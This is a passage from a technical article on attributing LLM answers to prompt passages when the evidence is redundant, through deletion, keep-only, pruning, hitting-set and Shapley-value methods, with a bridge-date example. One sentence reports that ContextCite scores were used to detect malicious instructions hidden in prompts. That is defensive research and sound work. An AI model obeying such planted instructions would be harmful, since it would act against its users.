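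The tester must also choose whether to treat the model's memory as fixed. Meliou and colleagues let the user declare some records fixed, so that no contingency can delete them. If the model remembers the bridge's date and the tester treats that memory as fixed, no passage is a cause, because the model gives the same answer whichever passages are deleted. If the tester's equations include the memory as something that could be missing, A, B, C and D are causes again. Each now scores 1/4 instead of 1/3, because the memory must also be removed before the answer depends on any of them. But deleting passages cannot remove the memory, so a deletion test cannot create the situation this calculation assumes.

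### Contingencies that admit too many causes

Critics of the 2005 definition have found many cases in which it counts an irrelevant event as a cause because it considers circumstances far from the actual ones. In one case, a bodyguard has put an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin decides not to poison it, and the victim survives. Survival would have depended on the antidote if there had been poison, so the definition makes the bodyguard's act a cause of the survival, though most people would say it wasn't.

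A prompt can contain the same kind of unneeded protection. Suppose it includes A and a notice that the date on the bridge's plaque is wrong, but no passage gives the plaque's date. Under the 2005 definition, the notice is still a cause, because it would have mattered if the plaque's date had been in the prompt. Under the modified definition, it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of the plaque's date. Under the database version, it is neither a cause nor part of one if the tester can only delete passages, since no deletion makes the answer depend on it.

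In a case from Jonathan Livengood, a candidate wins an election 17–2. The 2005 definition counts only the 17 supporters as causes of the victory. But if a third candidate is also standing and gets no votes, it counts the two voters who opposed the winner as causes too. If eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, the result would have been 9–2–8, and one opposing voter switching to the third candidate would then have tied the leaders at nine. The modified definition excludes the opposing voters because it does not allow changing the eight supporters' votes as a contingency.

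Freezing variables at their actual values does not remove every such case. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If the tester freezes the poisoning, survival depends on the antidote, so all versions of the definition count the bodyguard as a cause, even though there would have been no poison without the antidote. Halpern proposes excluding contingencies that are much less normal than what happened, such as the assassin adding poison without the antidote. The same remedy could weaken the verdict on Suzy, which depends on a contingency in which an accurate rock misses its target.

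### Sufficient sets with a counterfactual condition

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) combines Wright's idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set with the requirement that a cause make a difference. The definition uses structural equations but does not depend on holding variables fixed or changing them as a contingency.

By this definition, one fact directly causes a second if it is enough, together with other actual facts, to produce the second under the relevant equation, and those other facts are not enough without it. One fact causes another if a chain of direct causes connects them. Suzy's throw led to her rock hitting the bottle, which led to the bottle shattering. No such chain connects Billy's throw to the shattering, because his rock never hit.

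The chain alone would count some strange things as causes. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Because she does not throw, her rock does not hit, which allows Billy's rock to hit and shatter the bottle. Her not throwing would then be a cause of the shattering. Similarly, if A is missing and the model falls back on B, the absence of A would be a cause of the answer 1931.

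Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition. If the candidate had been different, it must not have led to the same outcome through the same chain, or through only some of its steps. A cause can therefore change how the outcome comes about without changing whether it occurs. Suzy's throw passes because without it, the bottle would still have shattered, but through Billy's hit, which was not a step in the original chain. Her failure to throw does not pass, because a throw would have broken the bottle through the step "whether Suzy's rock hits", which is already part of the chain.

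This avoids the awkward supposition that Billy's accurate rock misses. It also excludes some facts that played no part in the outcome but that the 2005 definition counts as causes. Suppose the bridge prompt contains C but neither B nor D, and the search software adds A only because D is missing. C is useless without D, and the model answers from A. The 2005 definition still counts C as a cause, because if D had been present, the software would have left A out and the answer would have depended on C. Beckers describes a case with the same structure and rejects that verdict, because no sufficient set of actual facts needed C.

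*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also notes that Halpern's modified definition does not separately require sufficiency, whereas Beckers requires a cause to belong to a set that is enough for the outcome. In the bridge example, Halpern's definition yields {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, the sets whose removal changes the answer. Beckers's definition yields {A}, {B} and {C, D}, the sets that can produce the answer.

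Beckers's definition classifies the causes as a reader of citations would probably want for the two language models with two copies of the date. If the model uses both copies, each is a cause in its own right, as Schaffer argued about the two rocks. If it stops at A, only A is a cause. But applying the definition requires an equation that specifies whether the model uses B when A is present, and every possible deletion result is consistent with both answers.

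## Finding the alternative evidence and removing it together

Deleting passages can show whether the answer depends on the fact being somewhere in the documents, even though it cannot show whether a model used B when A was also in the prompt. The tester has to remove every evidence path at once, and finding them all is hard. If the tester misses one, the answer stays the same and looks as though it came from the model's memory.

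### Four steps for testing fact dependence

1. State the fact that the answer needs, for example "net income in fiscal 2015 was 629,551". If the answer is a ratio, it needs two facts, and the tester should test each separately.
2. Find every passage that establishes the fact alone. "Fully 92%" is a copy of "92%", but a note saying "see page 16" is not a copy, and neither is a table caption that gives no value.
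3. Look for combinations. The tester reads what is left and asks whether anyone could work out the value from it.
4. Remove every copy and at least one passage from each combination, then ask the question again.

In the bridge example, that means removing A, B and just one of C and D, which leaves more of the prompt intact.

The definitions in the first two steps come from Yuan and colleagues. They exclude questions such as how many line plots a report contains, because no particular place in the document states the answer. They also leave loose restatements out of the set to be masked. These restatements could still help a model guess, so a careful tester would run the removal twice, once masking them and once leaving them in.

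Combinations of evidence are easy to overlook. In the masking experiment, 30 correct control answers from InternVL3-8B and GPT-6.1 Sol remained correct after masking. In five of these cases, the model could count or infer the answer from the rest of the pages, so a search for copies would not have found this evidence.

The tester should count any different answer as a change, not only an admission that the answer is missing. Yuan and colleagues told the models to reply "Not answerable" if the document did not contain the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for only five of the 98 masked control facts. More often it gave a wrong value, such as 72 instead of 92.

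### Finding copies automatically

Reading a long document for copies is slow, so Yuan and colleagues automated the search. Their pipeline starts from one region of a page, such as a region that a model has cited, and uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to read it:

1. The model sees the region, the question and the answer. It writes the fact as one sentence and lists the numbers, names or short phrases that express it, exactly as printed. Yuan and colleagues call these key strings.
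2. Software gathers candidate blocks of text from pages that contain a key string and from the ten pages that best match the fact in a keyword search.
3. The model looks at each candidate and answers yes or no to whether it states the same claim by itself, with the same values.
4. The software masks the original region and every candidate that the model accepted.

The table shows how many answers stayed correct under each mask when the prompt contained a copy. The masks cover whole blocks of text rather than single lines, so some figures differ from those of the earlier experiment.

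| What the mask covers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence | 86% | 77% | 76% |
| Gold evidence and copies the pipeline found | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gold evidence and all annotated copies | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| Gold evidence and every block with a key string | 21% | 19% | 8% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the pipeline lowered survival by 48 points, while masking every annotated copy lowered it by 62. The pipeline therefore achieved 78% of that reduction, and the result was about the same for the other two models. Each model had only 25 to 29 answers, so the 95% intervals for these percentages run from about 50% to 100%. The pipeline did less well on GPT-6.1 Sol, where survival fell from 94% to 69%.

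When Yuan and colleagues added random blocks of the same extra area to the gold mask, survival changed by less than five points in either direction, so the drop does not come from hiding more of the page.

These results are better than the detector's performance over whole documents would suggest. It found 47% of the pages with annotated copies, and half of the pages it accepted were right. A reviewer then examined the 28 accepted pages that the annotators had not marked and found real copies on ten of them. Counting those, recall (the share of copies found) rises to 55% and precision (the share of accepted pages that are right) to 68%. Recall was still below the target of at least 70% that Yuan and colleagues had set. The masking worked fairly well anyway because the detector only has to find copies that are in the prompt, and it found one for 21 of the 29 facts that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered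 correctly.

A cruder rule skips the model's check and masks every block that contains a key string. It lowers survival at least as much as masking the annotated copies does, but it masks three times as much area as the pipeline. Only 27% of the blocks it adds contain a copy, compared with 61% for the pipeline, because a string like "41%" often refers to something else. It also changed whether the model answered correctly on 9.5% of control questions, which have no annotated copies, compared with 3.3% for the pipeline.

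If an answer survives the cruder mask, the tester has good reason to look for a combination, a picture or a memorised fact, since little text containing the value is left. A change in the answer is more convincing under the pipeline's mask, because that mask removes less unrelated material.

Neither mask is designed to find combinations, so the pipeline would leave C and D in the bridge prompt and the model would still answer 1931.

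### Searching without a copy detector

A tester can also find the paths without deciding what counts as a copy, by checking which passages are enough for the model to give its answer. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a search of this type that works with any model. In its simplest form, the tester deletes one passage at a time and puts it back only if the answer changes. After the tester has tried each passage once, the remaining passages normally form a minimal sufficient set. The tester then removes that set from the original prompt and repeats the search on the rest, until the rest no longer gives the answer.

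Here is the search on the bridge example, with deletions tried in the order E, D, C, B, A. Each prompt is one call to the model.

| Round | Prompts that give 1931 | Prompts that do not | Set found | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE, ABCD, ABC, AB, A | No passages | {A} | 6 |
| 2 | BCDE, BCD, BC, B | No passages | {B} | 5 |
| 3 | CDE, CD | C, D | {C, D} | 4 |
| 4 | None | E | None | 1 |

The search takes 16 calls, whereas testing every combination of five passages takes 32. The saving grows quickly with the number of passages. With 20 passages, three of which each state the fact, the search takes at most 61 calls, while testing every combination takes more than a million.

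Removing all the sets together changes the answer but may remove more passages than necessary. The tester can put the passages back one at a time, leaving each one in the text if the original answer does not return. If the tester starts with D, this reduces the removed set from {A, B, C, D} to {A, B, C}, which is a minimal flipping set.

Carter and colleagues use a more careful version that needs the model's probabilities. At each step, it tries deleting each remaining passage in turn and removes the one whose loss lowers the answer's probability least. It continues until nothing is left, even after the probability falls below a chosen threshold, because further deletions may raise it again. It then adds passages back, starting with the last one removed, until the probability reaches the threshold. For 20 passages, finding the first set alone takes more than 200 calls.

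Their experiments also show why the search has to use the model under test. They studied a network that predicted ratings from beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about aroma. Those sentences alone often did not preserve the network's prediction. Sets that were enough for one network were typically not enough for another trained on the same task.

Some benchmarks list alternative sets of evidence. FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, gives one or more sets of sentences for each claim marked as supported or refuted. These sets are a good starting point, but they record what was enough for the annotators. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a fact-checking system on claims from FEVER and two other benchmarks. In 34 cases the system wrongly reported that it lacked the evidence to decide, although the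 prompt contained the complete annotated evidence in 33 of them. In 18 of those 33, automatic rules had overridden the model's verdict, so whether evidence is sufficient also depends on the software around the model.

### Faster searches and a recent use of pruning

Deleting several passages at once saves calls. Programmers have long used delta debugging to find the part of an input that makes a program fail. It splits the input in half and tests each half alone. If neither half makes the program fail, it tries removing each piece in turn, then moves to smaller pieces. If exactly one of 32 passages is enough alone, halving finds it in at most ten calls. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies this method to the worked examples in a prompt, and *SkillReducer* (2026) uses it to shorten the descriptions that help an AI agent choose a skill.

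Larger steps can also leave unneeded material behind. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) adapts the search by Carter and colleagues to large images by masking several pixels per step. The sets it finds are still sufficient, but they may be bigger than those from the slower search.

*MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) uses pruning to select evidence for fact-checking. The system checks claims about 195 short videos against descriptions of frames, speech transcripts and web search results. It adds items in order of relevance until a model judges, with at least 80% confidence, that they are enough for a verdict. It then tries removing each item and discards it if the rest are still enough. Pruning reduces the average number of items from 5.4 to 4.1 with no significant change in accuracy.

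Chen and colleagues note that the remaining set may not be the smallest possible, and that several compact sets can support the same verdict. Their system stops at one set, which is enough for its purpose, but someone testing fact dependence would miss any backup set. The system also relies on a model to judge whether the evidence is enough. Qwen2.5-72B ended with a single item for 60% of the videos, compared with 17% for Claude Sonnet 4, and Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen was stopping too early. Someone testing fact dependence can avoid this problem by comparing the answers themselves.

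### Why a flipping set must touch every sufficient set

Both minimal flipping sets in the bridge example, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, are hitting sets, meaning that each contains at least one passage from each of the sufficient sets {A}, {B} and {C, D}.

If extra passages never take the answer away, removing passages doesn't change the answer as long as one sufficient set is left intact. The answer changes once the removal takes at least one passage from every minimal sufficient set, because no sufficient set remains. The minimal flipping sets are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

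*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) proves the corresponding result for faulty machines. One example is a circuit that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but it outputs the reverse. Two gates, X1 and X2, compute the sum digit, so at least one of them must be faulty. If X1, A2 and O1 all worked, they would produce the correct carry, so at least one of those three must be faulty too. A diagnosis must include at least one gate from each group. The minimal diagnoses are X1 alone, X2 with A2, and X2 with O1.

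Reiter calls each group a conflict set. It corresponds to a sufficient set of passages, and a diagnosis to a flipping set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues extended the result to machine learning in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020). They proved that the minimal sets of input values that guarantee a prediction and the minimal sets whose change can alter it are hitting sets of each other. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) likewise matches the sets that guarantee a prediction to Reiter's conflict sets and the sets that can alter it to his diagnoses.

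A tester can use this relation to find the minimum number of passages to remove. In the bridge example, the search found three sufficient sets with no passages in common. Changing the answer requires removing at least one passage from each set, so the tester can skip every test that removes only one or two passages.

It also helps with sets that overlap. Suppose the bridge prompt has another passage, H, that also gives 1930 as the year Mayor Ellis took office. Then {C, H} is sufficient too. The earlier search finds {C, D}, removes both passages and misses {C, H}, because H is useless without C. This does no harm if the tester only wants to change the answer, but it leaves the list of possible sources incomplete.

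*Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2017) describes a search that can find overlapping sets. To apply it to passages, the tester lists the sufficient sets found so far and removes a minimal hitting set of that list. If the answer changes, the removed passages are a flipping set. If the answer stays the same, the remaining passages must contain a sufficient set that is not on the list, and the tester prunes them to find it. With H in the prompt, removing A, B and D leaves the answer at 1931, and pruning the remaining passages yields {C, H}. Removing A, B and C then changes the answer.

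Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice. The search must also rule out repeats correctly. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's original algorithm could miss some diagnoses and published a corrected version.

### Too many sets to list

In the earlier film review example, removing any eight of the fourteen favorable reviews changes the answer. There are 3,003 ways to choose those eight. Listing them all would take thousands of calls and give the reader very little information.

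A tester who only wants to establish fact dependence can stop at the first flipping set, since one is enough to show that the answer depended on the documents. *RAGE Against the Machine* (2024) presents a tool for finding minimal removals that change an answer, and the tool also skips parts of the search to keep it manageable. If the full pattern matters, a rule such as "the answer changes if at least eight favorable reviews are missing" is easier to read than a list of flipping sets. For this reason, *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) proposes searching for if-then rules about which sources the prompt keeps or omits.

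### Passages that break an answer

The hitting-set argument requires the test to be monotone, meaning that adding a passage can never take the answer away. Reiter's conflict sets meet this requirement, because a conflict set remains one when it gains more components. *SkillReducer* notes that delta debugging also assumes monotonicity.

Language models do not always meet it. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models the passage with the answer alongside competing passages that looked relevant. They then replaced the strongest competitors with less relevant passages, keeping the number and length of passages the same. The share of responses that included the right answer rose by 7 points for one model and 9 for the other. The competitors had therefore kept the models from giving some correct answers even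 though the right passage was present.

The earlier prompt contains A, the misleading plaque (G) and the notice that the plaque is wrong (F). A alone is enough for the answer 1931, but deleting only F changes the answer to 1929. {F} is therefore a flipping set that does not overlap the sufficient set {A}, and a search limited to sets containing A would miss it.

Pruning can also stop too soon. If the tester deletes F first, the answer changes, so the tester restores it. The tester then deletes G without effect and finds that A is necessary. This leaves {A, F}, although F became unnecessary once G was removed. A second pass would remove F, so the tester should continue until no single deletion preserves the answer. Even then, there may be a smaller set that can be reached only by deleting two passages at once.

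The tester should also add other passages back to each set and check whether the answer stays the same. {A} fails this check when the tester adds back G without F, but {A, F} passes. If "sufficient" means that the answer stays the same no matter which other passages are present, the hitting-set relation is exact again. The search is meant to avoid checking every combination, so the tester can try a random sample and report how many additions changed the answer.

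### Answers that change by chance

The same prompt can produce different answers. Pavlíček and colleagues ran one version of their fact-checking system twice on 293 claims. The model received identical requests, with randomness in its output turned off, but 20 of its verdicts changed. Another pair of runs agreed on every claim, so the rate varies.

A chance change matters more in a search than in a single test, because one wrong result can misdirect every later deletion. If each call in the bridge search had an independent 20 in 293 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in 16 calls would be 68%. Running each prompt five times and taking the majority answer would reduce that chance to about 4%.

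The tester should also keep the remaining passages in their original order. Pavlíček and colleagues found accuracies of 65% and 61% on one benchmark when the system read the same passages in different orders for 31 of 100 claims. Chance variation between runs probably caused some of that difference, but fixing the order removes one possible cause.

### Large deletions and unnatural prompts

Removing every path can leave a document full of gaps, and the model may change its answer because the prompt looks strange. Testers can check for this by comparing the result with random removals of equal size that leave every known path intact. If the answer also changes in half of the random removals, the planned removal is weak evidence about whether the model used the fact. Yuan and colleagues matched their random masks by area, and a tester who deletes text can match by word count.

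Short prompts leave little to remove at random. In the bridge example, E is the only passage outside the paths, so removing any three passages would break at least one path. The tester can add several unrelated passages before the test begins, or replace deleted passages with unrelated ones of the same length. Replacements should not introduce competing evidence, as a passage about a different bridge might if it included a date.

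The choice of filler can affect the result. Carter and colleagues found that replacing part of an input with zeros changed predictions more than replacing it with average values, which suggests that the zeros were themselves informative to the model. A tester can repeat the final removal with a second type of filler to see whether the answer still changes.

### Discarded passages that the model used

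The search on the bridge example discards B in the first round because A is still there, but the model may have used B when it had all five passages. If the tester had tried deleting A first and B last, the first set would have been {B}. If a tester stops after one set and calls it the source, the answer therefore depends mostly on the order of the deletions.

Completing all the rounds corrects this for A and B, and running the search in several orders can reveal overlapping sets. But the model may also have used a passage that belongs to no minimal set, such as the one that dates the opening only to "the early 1930s". Pruning would drop that passage and keep A, even if the model had used it to confirm that 1931 was plausible. The tester should therefore describe the sets as evidence that could have produced the answer, not as the evidence the model used.

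## Testing whether a passage is enough, and dividing credit among duplicates

At each step, a pruning search checks whether the remaining passages are enough for the answer. A tester can run the same check on one citation by keeping the cited passage and deleting all the others. In the bridge example, this keep-only test distinguishes passage A, which states the year, from passage E, which is irrelevant, even though both have a leave-one-out score of zero.

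### Keeping a passage and deleting it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, paired the keep-only test with deletion. ERASER is a benchmark for models that assign labels to texts, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It has seven collections of texts in which people marked the words or sentences that justify each label. Let m be the probability that the model gives to its original label, and let r be the part of the text that supposedly explains it. Then

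comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without r)

sufficiency = m(full text) − m(r alone)

Suppose the model gives its label a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.30 without r and 0.85 with r alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. Sufficiency is easy to misread because lower is better. A score near zero means that the model gives the label about the same probability with r alone as with the full text.

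DeYoung and colleagues used the two scores to compare ways of picking out important words. On claims from FEVER, words chosen by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the results of many altered inputs, scored 0.212 for comprehensiveness and 0.014 for sufficiency. Random words scored 0.034 and 0.122, and the words to which the network paid most attention scored almost the same, at 0.037 and 0.122. DeYoung and colleagues offered these measures as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

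They took low comprehensiveness as a sign that the chosen words had not influenced the label. With redundant evidence, it can also mean that r leaves out other text that supports the same label. A citation to A in the bridge prompt scores zero on both measures, which is the worst possible result for comprehensiveness and a perfect one for sufficiency.

### Four combinations of results

A tester who runs both tests on a passage can get any of four results.

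| | Deleting it changes the answer | Deleting it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping it alone preserves the answer** | Enough and needed | Enough but not needed |
| **Keeping it alone loses the answer** | Needed but not enough | Neither |

In the simple case, a passage is both enough and needed. The model can answer from that passage alone but not from the rest of the prompt. Passage A would be both enough and needed if B, C and D were missing.

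A passage is redundant if it is enough to produce the answer but not needed, which is the result for A and B in the full bridge prompt. The answer could also come from a copy of the passage, a combination of passages or the model's memory. To detect memory, the tester also has to ask the question with no passages.

A passage that is needed but not enough usually works only in combination with another passage. For example, C is needed but not enough in a prompt that contains only C and D. The same is true of the notice that the date on the bridge's plaque is wrong, when the prompt also contains the misleading plaque and A.

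Failing both tests is weak evidence that a passage is irrelevant. In the full bridge prompt, C and D fail both, just as E does, although C and D together yield 1931. Each of the twenty film reviews also fails both.

### Adding the two scores together

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used the pair of tests to improve a model's citations. For each statement in an answer, their software computes

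drop = log p(statement | all text) − log p(statement | all text except the citation)

hold = log p(statement | the citation alone) − log p(statement | all text)

The reward for a citation is the sum of the two. The "all text" terms cancel, which leaves

reward = log p(statement | the citation alone) − log p(statement | all text except the citation)

The reward therefore compares the answer's probability given only the cited text with its probability given only the rest. To see how the reward treats redundancy, suppose the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 when an evidence path is intact and 0.01 otherwise. Removing every evidence path then lowers the log probability of 1931 by about 4.5.

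| Passages in the prompt | Citation | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, E | A | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| A, B, C, D, E | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D, E | C | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D, E | C | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| A, B, C, D, E | A, B and C | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Citing a passage that has a backup and citing half of a necessary pair both get a summed reward of zero, so only the separate scores distinguish the two cases. The last row shows that the reward is also higher for citing every path to a fact than for citing one good source.

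Even so, the reward improved citations on a benchmark of long documents. The model proposed ten citations for each statement, about five of them distinct, and the software kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on the selected citations and then selecting again raised it to 79.1. On HotpotQA, selecting by the drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, by the hold alone to 67.0, and by their sum to 68.8.

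Chuang and colleagues want citations to show which sources the model used, and they argue that their reward serves this aim. But on their benchmark, GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement, so the higher scores show that more citations were correct without showing that more were faithful.

The selected citations were also slightly longer than the originals. When Chuang and colleagues trained a model on them without correcting for this, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9 to 62.9. They fixed this by padding the shorter, rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished them from the selected ones. Copies may be one reason the citations were longer, given how the reward scores them, but the experiment did not measure how many facts had copies.

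### Where the keep-only test misleads

Testing one passage at a time misses passages that are enough only together. Chuang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping all of a citation's sentences together. A citation to C and D would pass their test, although neither passage would pass alone.

Cutting text into small pieces creates a similar difficulty. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Keeping only the last sentence leaves "he" unidentified, and deleting only the sentence about Charlie makes "he" appear to mean John. Keeping paragraphs whole can reduce this risk, but each piece then includes more irrelevant text.

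A passage can also pass the keep-only test when the model never used it. Suppose a model takes 1931 from A, ignores B and cites B. If we keep only B, the model has to rely on it and still answers 1931. Most post-rationalised citations will pass too, because a passage that supports a claim will usually lead a model to that claim when nothing else is available. In this respect, the test is more like an automated citation checker than a test of faithfulness.

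A short prompt may also make the passage easier to use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B answered questions from the HotpotQA and Natural Questions benchmarks more accurately when they gave it only the most influential sentences from the original prompt. They suggest that irrelevant text had sometimes caused the model to misinterpret the right source. A passage can therefore be enough by itself even if the model would have overlooked or misread it in the full prompt.

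### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Deletion and keep-only tests use prompts at opposite extremes, with almost everything present or almost everything gone. C fails at both extremes but would supply the missing piece in a prompt that contained only D and E. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define measures that cover a whole range of cases:

- The probability of necessity applies to cases in which the cause and the effect both occurred. It is the share of them in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
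- The probability of sufficiency applies to cases in which neither occurred. It is the share of them in which the cause would have produced the effect.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency applies to all cases. It is the share in which the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency can differ greatly, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 patients died with it and 14 in 1,000 without it, so it looks nearly harmless. Outside the experiment, half of all patients chose the drug. Of those who took it, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who did not. Because non-users are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 in 1,000 of all patients, which is also how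 many would die if nobody took the drug. Every user who died would therefore have survived without the drug, so the probability of necessity is 1. The probability of sufficiency is at most 0.031, because the drug would have killed at most 3.1% of the patients who survived without taking it.

For the bridge, the cases are the 32 prompts a tester can make by keeping or deleting each of the five passages. If all 32 are equally likely, the probabilities are as follows.

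| Passage | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3/8 | 1 | 3/8 |
| C or D | 1/7 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding A to a prompt without an answer always produces 1931, so its probability of sufficiency is 1. A is necessary only if B is absent (probability 1/2) and C and D are not both present (probability 3/4), so the probability that A is necessary is 3/8. The probability of sufficiency for C is 1/2, compared with zero in the keep-only test, because half of the prompts that lack both C and an answer contain its partner, D.

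Doctors cannot both give and withhold a drug from the same patient, so Tian and Pearl can often give only upper and lower bounds on these probabilities. A tester can run a model on both versions of a prompt and count the results. Treating the 32 prompts as equally likely is still a convention, since search software does not drop half of its results at random. Tian and Pearl also note that these probabilities are too crude for processes with several stages, where the definition of a cause has to include the intermediate steps.

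### Averaging over every order

Some methods combine the results of many deletions into one score for each passage. This would be easy if passages contributed independently, because a tester could add up their leave-one-out scores. Liu and colleagues rely on that assumption to save time by scoring whole paragraphs first, then scoring sentences only within the best ones. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But HotpotQA has few copied facts, and the assumption fails when facts are copied. In the bridge example, A, B and C each have a leave-one-out score of zero, yet removing all three loses the answer.

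Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing credit in 1953, for games in which players cooperate. To apply it to passages, let v(S) be the value of a set of passages S, such as 1 if it yields the answer and 0 if it does not. With n passages in total, the Shapley value of passage j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of passages in S. Equivalently, suppose we add the passages to an empty prompt one at a time in a random order and credit the passage that makes the answer appear. A passage's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

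E never makes the answer appear, so we can ignore it and count only the 24 possible orders of A, B, C and D in the bridge example. A gets the credit if it arrives before B and before the second of C and D. It arrives before B in 12 orders, but in two of those C and D have already supplied the date, which leaves 10 of 24, or 5/12. C gets the credit only if D comes first and C second, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders, or 1/12. By symmetry, B gets 5/12 and D gets 1/12, so the four values add up to 1.

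Shapley values always sum to the difference between the value of the full prompt and that of the empty one. They therefore show that the answer depends on the documents, even though all five leave-one-out scores are zero.

Averaging also loses information. When there are only two passages, the Shapley value of each is the average of how much the score rises when it is added to an empty prompt and how much the score falls when it is deleted from the full one. If the passages are copies, adding either to an empty prompt raises the score by 1 and deleting either from the full prompt changes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If both are needed, adding either alone changes nothing and deleting either lowers the score by 1, so each value is again 1/2. The two tests distinguish these cases if their results are kept separate.

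### Fitting a line to random deletions

Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed ContextCite to get scores from far fewer prompts:

1. The software makes a set of prompts, often 32, by keeping or deleting each sentence with a probability of 1/2.
2. For each prompt, it records how probable the model finds its original answer, converted to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
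3. It fits a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences are present, using a method called lasso that sets small weights to zero.
4. The weight of each sentence is its score.

In one example with 98 sentences, 32 prompts were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for an answer about the weather in Antarctica. So few prompts can be enough because the number needed depends mostly on how many sentences matter, and only weakly on the total number of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to look for malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, and the malicious instruction had the highest score in more than 95% of cases.

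If the lasso penalty is left out and the linear model predicts whether the answer is 1931, the bridge example has an exact solution. Each weight is the share of random prompts in which the passage makes the difference, so it equals Tian and Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency. A and B get 3/8, C and D get 1/8, and E gets zero. The fitted line is

5/16 + 3/8 × (A + B) + 1/8 × (C + D)

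where each letter is 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights look reasonable, but the line predicts badly.

| Deleted | Predicted value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.31 | 1 |
| A | 0.94 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.56 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0.44 | 0 |
| Everything | 0.31 | 0 |

The answer remains when A and B are deleted and disappears only when C is deleted too. The line wrongly predicts that deleting A and B causes most of the drop in the answer's probability and that deleting C as well adds little. Using log-odds avoids impossible predictions, such as a probability of 1.31, but does not make the passages contribute independently.

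Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information, because the answer would change only if all of them were removed. As a safeguard, they suggest setting aside some of the random prompts and checking how well the scores predict the results for those prompts.

### Credit shrinks as support grows

If n passages are exact copies and the answer can't be reached without at least one of them, each has a Shapley value of 1/n, because each is equally likely to come first in a random ordering. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is also 1/n in this case. If each passage is instead deleted independently with probability 1/2, a copy makes a difference only when the other n − 1 copies are all absent, which happens with probability 1/2^(n−1).

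| Number of copies | Leave-one-out | Shapley value of each | Random half-deletion score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Each passage's score falls as more passages state the same fact. A fixed threshold for an acceptable citation would therefore reject citations for the best-supported facts first.

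A tester can correct the Shapley values by adding up the scores of all the copies, which always gives 1. This does not work for random half-deletions, because the total also shrinks as the number of copies grows, to about 0.02 with ten copies.

Ten copies would also defeat a run of 32 random prompts. Only one random prompt in 1,024 lacks all ten, so the answer would survive in all 32 prompts about 97% of the time. The fitted model would then have no examples in which the answer disappeared, and it could give every copy a score of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues interpret a statement with no attributed source as coming from the language model's training, so a fact that appears ten times in the prompt could look memorized. Their safeguard might not help, because the prompts set aside for checking would almost always contain a copy too.

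### How the scores perform on real prompts

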